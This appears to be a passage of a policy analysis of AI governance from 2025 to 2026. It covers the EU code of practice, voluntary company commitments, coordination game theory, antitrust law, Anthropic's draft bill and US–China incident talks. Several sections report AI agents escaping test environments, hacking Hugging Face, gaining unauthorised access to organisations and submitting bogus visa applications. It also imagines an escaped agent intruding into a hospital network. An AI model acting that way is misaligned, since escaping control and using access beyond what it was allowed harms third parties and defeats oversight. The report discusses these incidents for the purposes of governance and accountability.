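Euronews (2025) reported that some 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic also signed. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, down from 28 in April. One company had been added and eight were no longer listed, none of them frontier developers.

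Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, not the two on transparency and copyright. In a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*, xAI said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. It still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means.

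No Chinese company was among the first signatories, as TechInformed noted, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were still absent from the list in September 2026. The Act applies to any models they offer on the EU market. But the code has so far failed to get Chinese and American developers to accept the same text.

### What signing changes now that the Commission can impose fines

For the first year, the AI Office could do little more than talk to companies. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, access models to test them, order companies to reduce risks, and restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on sale when the duties began, the Commission cannot enforce the rules until August 2027.

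Companies that sign are still subject to all of this. The main benefit of signing is that they know in advance what the AI Office will accept as evidence of compliance. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Signatories can discuss how to apply the code in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, so they keep some influence over its interpretation, which Meta gave up by not signing.

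The AI Office says it prefers to begin with informal compliance talks. It sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks.

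Although the code is voluntary, it affects how companies can answer questions about external evaluation. The AI Office can hold a signatory to its promise of outside testing. Meta, which did not sign, can reply that the Act never required such testing, but it then has to convince the AI Office that its internal tests are good enough.

Incidents in the summer of 2026 presented a more difficult case. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic's Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. At a summit in Dublin in October, Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

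Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. That interpretation is sensible policy, though a court might find that it stretches the Act's wording. Another argument avoids the problem by treating the incidents as evidence that the companies assessed their risks badly.

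In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had not fined either company. Both had signed the code, including its safety chapter, so signing did not guarantee that their tests were secure.

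### Too much access, or too many demands

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in April 2025 that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had used them to weaken the rules. Euronews (2025) reported that the groups based this on interviews and lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes one confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The European Writers' Council, which took part in the drafting, also complained that the procedure favoured the industry.

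In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made the complaint more specific in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, writing that the Commission had given a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. The two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

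Providers had extra access through separate workshops, which were official policy. The Commission defends this on the grounds that providers would have to carry out the measures and that the minutes kept everyone else informed. The chairs wrote in the third draft that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible. The defence of the workshops is reasonable, because an organisation such as a writers' association cannot explain how long a safety test takes, but it does not justify showing the latest text to only some participants. High-level minutes are also a poor substitute for a record of which company asked for which change.

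It is less clear whether the companies' access decided the outcome. The shorter list of risks fits the critics' account, but outside testing stayed in the code despite the companies' objections, and Meta would probably not have refused to sign a text it had managed to rewrite. The critics were also not neutral, since they wanted stricter rules.

Companies made the opposite complaint, that unelected experts were adding duties legislators had never approved. The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code, and businesses pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the Act. The Commission refused to delay and later confirmed, together with the member states' AI Board, that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. This was a political response to the complaint, but only the EU's courts can finally rule on what the Act requires.

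In some places the code may require less than the law. The Act requires providers to document the energy used to develop a model, but the code allegedly exempts some of them. A member of the European Parliament complained, and the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. Those who draft the details of a law can require too little as well as too much, and people who weren't involved in the drafting can file complaints.

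### What an international negotiation would lack

Under the Act, a company that does not sign the code must still prove compliance in another way. In an invented example, following the code costs a company €20 million a year, and proving compliance in its own way costs €30 million, including lawyers and the risk of a dispute, so signing saves €10 million. If there were no law, as with purely voluntary commitments, refusing would cost nothing, and the company would sign only if the gain to its reputation or sales was worth at least €20 million. This difference helps explain why so many companies signed a text that their own industry had attacked.

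The law also made partial signatures fairly harmless. xAI left out two chapters but was still bound by the legal duties behind them. A state that left chapters out of a treaty would not be bound by their contents. Letting states sign chapters separately would therefore be safe in an AI agreement only if another binding text imposed the same duties.

The AI Office could appoint the chairs without asking Meta or the American government. At an international conference, the United States and China would each want a say, and might prefer a weak chair to one who could write against their interests. The EU chairs could publish a text that important participants disliked, because the Commission and the member states only had to find it adequate. The American government, which sent a letter of protest, could have blocked the text at a conference working by consensus.

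Finally, the EU can threaten to remove a model from a market of about 450 million people. An international secretariat would have to rely on its members to close their own markets, and a government whose companies lead the industry may be reluctant to do so. President Trump has already put pressure on the Commission by accusing the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

Other parts of the procedure would work well for negotiating an international agreement. Independent experts could write the drafts, and everyone could comment on the same published text. Providers could explain in separate sessions what they are able to carry out, provided the record names them and shows what the drafters changed as a result.

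The EU passed broad duties first, wrote the technical code afterwards, and set a date after which the Commission could act alone. Governments could follow the same order: agree on a short treaty, pass its duties into national law, and then appoint experts to write the code with the companies. They would need to agree in advance who writes the rules if the experts miss the deadline. Otherwise, any company or government that preferred no code could delay it by continuing to comment.

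## Company commitments from Seoul to the White House, 2024–2026

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised not to build or release models whose risks they could not keep within limits. The British and South Korean governments announced these promises as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Unlike the EU code, the commitments were not backed by law. Over the next two years, developers made more such promises, withdrew at least one, and began drafting the laws they wanted to be regulated under.

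### What the companies promised, and how far they kept it

The signatories included most of the leading American developers, Mistral from France and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies joined later, two of them Chinese. The commitments probably attracted both American and Chinese developers because each company could set its own limits.

Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Each company would judge for itself whether this was the case.

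Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework. At the end of 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies that had published one, out of twenty signatories. Compliance with other promises is easier to dispute. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing its safety results at the same time. Google had published the results some weeks after the release. It maintained that it had kept its word, and the commitments gave nobody the authority to settle the dispute.

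Fifteen American companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The eight commitments included outside testing and the protection of model weights. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) carried out the most systematic scoring in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the commitments into a detailed marking scheme and scored all sixteen companies on their public disclosures.

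OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. On protecting model weights the average was only 17 per cent, because eleven companies scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54 per cent. Companies have good reason not to describe their security measures, so an outsider who relies on public documents cannot tell whether a company that scored zero was careless or protected its weights without saying how.

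A company can also change a promise that becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' abilities advanced beyond what its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would now hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models.

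Critics can fairly object that the pledge was supposed to withstand competition. Still, Anthropic's reasoning was more than an excuse, because a company willing to slow down with its rivals can have good reasons not to slow down alone.

### Why each company waits for the others

Game theorists call this situation an assurance game. Suppose companies A and B each choose between slowing down and racing. Each cell of the table lists invented payoffs, A's first and B's second.

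| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by matching what B does. Slowing down gives A 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and racing gives it 2 instead of 0 if B races. Let p be the probability A assigns to B slowing down. Slowing down then gives A an average of 4p, and racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so slowing down is better only if p is more than two thirds. A company that thinks its rival is equally likely to slow down or race will therefore race, even though both companies would prefer that both slow down (the top left-hand cell).

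Each company can sign a conditional commitment to slow down that takes effect only if the other signs too, so neither has to guess what the other will do.

| | B signs | B does not sign |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A signs** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **A does not sign** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Signing can now gain A two points and cannot cost it anything, however doubtful it is about B. The same goes for B.

With more companies, the promise needs a trigger, the minimum number of signatories for it to take effect. Suppose there are five companies, and each gets 2 if all of them race. If all five slow down, each gets 4. If only four slow down, those four get 3 each. If only three do, they get 1 each, because the two racers take their customers. A trigger of three could leave signatories worse off than if everyone raced, so a cautious company would refuse to sign. A trigger of four is safe, because signatories get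 at least 3 if the promise takes effect and lose nothing if it does not. A trigger of five gives every company a veto, like the one each of 44 states holds over the nuclear test ban treaty's entry into force.

A trigger does not stop cheating. In the first table, A has no reason to cheat once it is confident B has slowed down. But if racing against a slower rival were worth 5 to A instead of 3, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and A would gain by signing and then secretly continuing to race. Both companies would still sign a conditional promise if they expected both sides to keep it, but to expect that, they would need some way to monitor each other's laboratories.

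It is uncertain which game, in the game-theory sense, AI developers are playing. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, describes a model of a race between two players, from a preprint by the Belgian university KU Leuven and the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and doubt about whether there is a prize. In the "Trust" case, both players would rather pause but fear that the other will take advantage. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the other player rushes to catch up. The larger the winner's advantage, the less room there is for any agreement, so executives and presidents who say that the winner takes everything make restraint harder to arrange.

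### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. AI systems were starting to do much of the work of building their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

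1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
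3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, letting in embedded evaluators, immediately and without waiting for other companies. It could do so because this step requires spending money and giving up some secrecy but does not give a rival the lead. Slowing down does, and Amodei left that to the second step. The first step makes the second more believable, since embedded evaluators could tell one company whether the others had really slowed down.

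OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said that the company would also let evaluators in, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the plan but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That would be a much weaker promise, because a company may lose control of a dangerous model even if it never releases it, as the summer's incidents had shown.

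According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. If he means it, Meta would race whatever the others did. A promise that took effect only if every large American developer joined would then never take effect, and one that required fewer developers would have to be worth keeping while Meta carried on.

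Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Accenture would then receive $200 million a year from the company whose failures it is supposed to report. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but American bank supervisors answer to the government, which can order a bank to change its practices. An evaluator paid by the company may see as much as a bank supervisor does, but it has less protection and less power.

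Amodei expects good practice to spread without any formal trigger. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those rivals then become much more interested in it. This may well work for measures that help a company hire people. It did not save the pause pledge, because goodwill from recruits could not have made up for what a company would lose by pausing.

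### When rivals agree to slow down

A company may decide by itself to train its next model more slowly. If it promises to do so on condition that its competitors do the same, it has made an agreement with them, and competition authorities are very suspicious of agreements between rivals. The condition protects the company from slowing down alone, but it is also a prosecutor's best evidence of the agreement.

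In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. American engineers once had a professional rule against competing on price, which they defended by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In a closer precedent, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers in 1969, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled. A pact between AI developers would also be an agreement to hold back research, although its purpose would be to make the technology safer.

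Approval from a friendly president would not be enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that officials' informal consent did not protect oil companies that had fixed prices. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, which The New Indian Express describes as an antitrust waiver. Companies and governments have several ways to provide legal cover:

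- Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to sue over a planned agreement. This is fairly quick, but state governments and private plaintiffs can still sue.
- The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who follow them a defence against competition claims. The Trump administration used it in 2020 for medical supplies. It requires officials to supervise the agreement and to find a threat to national defence.
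- Congress could pass an exemption limited to safety. It would be the most secure, and would take longest.
- Congress or a regulator could order every developer to slow down. The companies would then be obeying a rule and would need no agreement with one another.

European law is somewhat more permissive. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement in which makers of washing machines stopped producing their least efficient models, because the energy savings outweighed the loss of choice. AI developers would have to show similar benefits, but the benefit of preventing a disaster that may never happen is harder to show than a reduction in electricity bills.

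Companies take much less legal risk by agreeing on how to test a model, or by lobbying together, than by agreeing on how fast to build one. Under a 1961 Supreme Court decision, competitors can generally ask the government together for a law that restricts competition, even though they could not legally agree on the same restriction privately. Companies that want to slow down therefore have a legal reason to draft legislation rather than make private agreements.

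### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Musk of xAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made commitments to Biden, did not sign.

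The accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
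3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The first layer responds to the summer's hacking incidents. None of the four layers limits what a company may train or how quickly. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company's auditor may test far less than another's. The companies agreed to meet and develop shared standards.

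*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", which is not a category in contract law. The text states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The accord went further on external audits than some signatories had gone by themselves. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg's own policy statement does not mention external audits, but he signed the accord's promise to have one. Signing together may have helped, since no company had to accept an auditor while its rivals refused.

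On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce federal competition law, among its other leaders. The announcement gave the task force no role in enforcing the accord. Two weeks later, however, Clayton said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that he was considering compulsory incident reports. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) connects this to a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing.

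Officials and the six companies met again on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
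| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

The auditors will therefore start a month before the companies have minimum standards for them to audit against. The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and stressed the need for common auditing standards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026). The task force has 120 days to report, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so its recommendations are due around 1 February, the day after the companies' second deadline. If Clayton recommends compulsory rules, the companies' own standards will probably serve as the first draft.

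### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic sent members of Congress a draft federal law on frontier AI, according to Business Today's summary of a report by Politico, which obtained the text. The draft would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered evaluators would review the developers regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The draft grew out of a framework Anthropic published in June, when Amodei wrote that the company meant to put substantial money behind its legislative proposals.

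On several points the October draft gives the government less power, or the companies more freedom, than the June framework.

| Subject | Framework of June | Draft bill of October |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A new agency could block its release | The Commerce Department must ask a federal judge; no other agency may act |
| How great the danger must be | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or severely injured |
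| Who pays and chooses evaluators | Evaluators have no financial ties to the company; a rating and assignment system prevents it from picking a lenient one | The company may pay evaluators directly, provided the fee does not depend on the result |
| State laws | A federal law may override them only if it is at least as strict as the framework | Federal law overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |

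The June column is based on Pielemeier and colleagues, except for the information on evaluators, which comes from The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under the October draft, the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. A model that helped someone make a chemical weapon would apparently not qualify, though the accord Anthropic had signed a month earlier includes chemical threats.

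Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that none of the incidents disclosed so far caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. That does not make the clause useless, because it addresses future danger rather than past damage. The larger swarm that Amodei fears, which would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, would easily meet the test. But the government would have to recognise the danger and persuade a judge before the agents acted, and OpenAI took about a week from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were probably responsible.

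Anthropic can defend the changes. Judges protect companies from an administration that wants to punish them for political reasons, and a bill giving an agency sweeping powers would be unlikely to pass while Trump opposed regulation. The text was also an early draft, and Congress had competing proposals. In his November essay, Amodei asked for more, including speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. Neither the law firm nor the newspaper mentions such limits in its account of the October draft.

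### Companies as pen-holders

Developers know things that legislators don't, such as how long a safety test takes and which records a training run leaves behind. The negotiators in Geneva used similar knowledge from the chemical companies. Companies can also draft quickly. The White House and six companies produced the accord within three weeks of Amodei's first essay, while the Council of Europe's AI convention still lacked enough ratifications two years after it opened for signature. Finally, a company that helped write the rules finds it awkward to attack them the way Meta attacked the EU code.

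The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and The New Indian Express applies this argument to Amodei's plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He adds that Anthropic was ahead in that competition and preparing to go public when it proposed a slower race. A general slowdown tends to preserve the companies' current ranking, whatever the motives of the company that proposes it.

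The companies' proposals also differ in ways that suit each company. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), by July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all wanted outside testing before release and a single American-led body to set standards. They disagreed about how much power that body should have. Google proposes an industry-funded body under government supervision, to which developers would certify their own models. OpenAI would strengthen the government's existing testing centre but does not say whether the centre could stop a release. Meta would lend the government staff and partly trained models, and rejects any review before release. A legislator who started from any one of these texts would give that company the drafter's advantage, much as the first draft at Camp David shaped what followed.

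The June framework would apply only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The American Conservative predicts that heavy rules would drive out new companies and leave a cartel of established ones, but this framework would exempt start-ups from the paperwork. They would also be exempt from the tests, which is a problem if a small company can train a dangerous model with better algorithms. Anthropic itself proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year for this reason.

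Smaller companies have a stronger complaint about who takes part in the talks. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, reports that in July the American government was negotiating voluntary standards with developers on when they could release new models and who would get access. The talks led to a White House meeting in August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading firms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the administration did not publish the resulting framework and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it. Companies that have not seen the rules cannot follow them, and customers may prefer suppliers that have seen them.

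The public had even less part in the drafting. Consumer and religious groups are among those the task force should consult, but that consultation comes after the accord was signed. Citizens learned about Anthropic's bill from a leak. A company is entitled to send Congress a private draft, as every other lobby does. But Congress could ask the company to publish the text with its reasons for each threshold, and have someone without a stake in the outcome decide whether the threshold should be $1 billion or 50 lives.

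## The US–China talks of 2026: a dialogue and an incident channel

The White House accord covers only American companies, and any agreement that also covers Chinese developers needs the Chinese government's consent. In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Neither measure limits what anyone may build. Each government published its own account, no joint text appears to exist, and in late November it was still unclear how the channel would work.

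### Three summits and a trade meeting

The two countries had tried a government dialogue before. Their leaders agreed to one in 2023, and officials held a first meeting in Geneva in May 2024, according to *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by Chinese state television's CCTV News. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, says the American experts wanted to discuss safety, while the Chinese experts wanted to discuss export controls.

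On the flight home from Beijing in May 2026, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" and, when asked which ones, said "the guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). China's foreign ministry was more definite, announcing on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

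Relations over AI then got worse. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones. China called the accusation groundless.

Twelve days later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China's commerce ministry later said that the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, which Bessent and He lead, and that its first session had already taken place (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

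An advantage of that arrangement is that the trade teams meet often and have reasons to keep meeting. It also puts AI safety in the same talks as tariffs and chips. If McGuire is right about what Chinese officials wanted in 2024, they will find it easy to ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the American account as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose lines on AI also appear in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published an eight-point list of results, and its ministries issued separate statements.

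| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" and continues to say "artificial intelligence" |
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November, or before the end of it |
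| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Misuse | Not in the lines on AI | Xi said the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI |

The Chinese column draws on Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the commerce ministry's statement. The reply about wording comes from Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Xi's remark about misuse comes from Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*.

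The two accounts match on both practical measures. They differ over the name, which Trump cares about because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, in effect politely declining to use the term.

The dispute over terminology would matter more in a binding text. On 29 September Trump ordered the US government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so in US government documents the new term covers everything the old one did. In the MIRI draft, superintelligence means something nobody has built. A lawyer who read "SI incident" in that sense could argue that no incident so far qualifies. Each government can use its own word in separate statements, but a shared text would need a definition both accepted.

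### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US government tightened the rules that keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures.

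Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Only Trump seems to have used the phrase. In its own account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for human control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On the same day, Trump said that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Because neither leader has defined the guardrails, the agreement does little more than allow officials to keep talking.

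Bessent made a more specific claim the next day, telling CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of the armed forces. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, but until China confirms it, the claim rests on Bessent's account alone.

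Bessent also gave two versions of the rule, the first covering "any" military decision and the second "major" military actions. The first would require a person's approval before a ship's automatic defences could shoot down an incoming missile, while the second probably would not. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is the clearest precedent but is narrower than either version.

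Human involvement may also achieve less than expected. CCTV News cites a CNN report that an American military AI system mistook a merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board it when an officer looked again and found that a chatbot had helped to write the intelligence report. People were involved throughout, yet they nearly acted on the system's mistake. A useful rule would have to cover what decision-makers know about the source of the advice they receive.

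The dialogue was due to hold a separate session by the end of November, but it is unclear whether it did. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle a package of tariff cuts and decide what happens when their trade truce expires on 10 January, so they will again have limited time for AI. Bessent said he was approaching that meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

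### What an incident channel needs

People often compare the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, an encrypted telegraph link that the two governments agreed on in June 1963 and put into service that August. Leaders using the hotline usually knew what their own forces were doing, but a company responsible for an AI incident may not know that it has happened, and its government will know even less.

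By early October, Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society, an American research organisation, had told CCTV News that he understood the channel was already running. Little evidence supports this. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, noted that Bessent did not say in his speech of 10 November whether the channel was running. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it.

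In an invented case, an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and enters a Chinese hospital's network, where it copies files and disrupts the appointments system. The hospital notices after two days and traces the intrusion to servers in the United States. The company notices after seven days, about as long as OpenAI took to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In between, Chinese officials cannot tell whether the intrusion is an accident, a crime or an American intelligence operation.

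| Element | What the governments must settle | What happens in this case without it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which events count as AI incidents | Washington treats the intrusion as ordinary hacking and sends no notice |
| Threshold | How serious an incident must be | Officials argue about whether a disrupted appointments system is serious enough |
| Time limit | How soon a notice is due, and from when | The company finishes a long internal inquiry first |
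| Contact point | Who answers, at any hour, with what technical help | Beijing's question waits in an embassy inbox |
| Domestic law | What companies must report to their own government | Washington has nothing to pass on, because the company has not told it |

Specialists already disagree about the threshold for reporting an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts a hospital. If an agent broke into a hospital's systems, Triolo's threshold would require the United States to notify China as soon as it learned of the intrusion, while Chan's might not require notice unless the hospital had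 to close. A low threshold seems better for a first agreement, since an unexplained intrusion can cause a crisis before anyone is hurt, but minor reports could soon overwhelm the two offices.

The definition also has to separate accidents from attacks. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes unexpected behaviour during AI research from the deliberate use of AI to do harm. A government will not report its own attack, but it might report one by criminals or terrorists. Bessent has mentioned the spread of cyber and biological weapons to such groups as a possible subject for the dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

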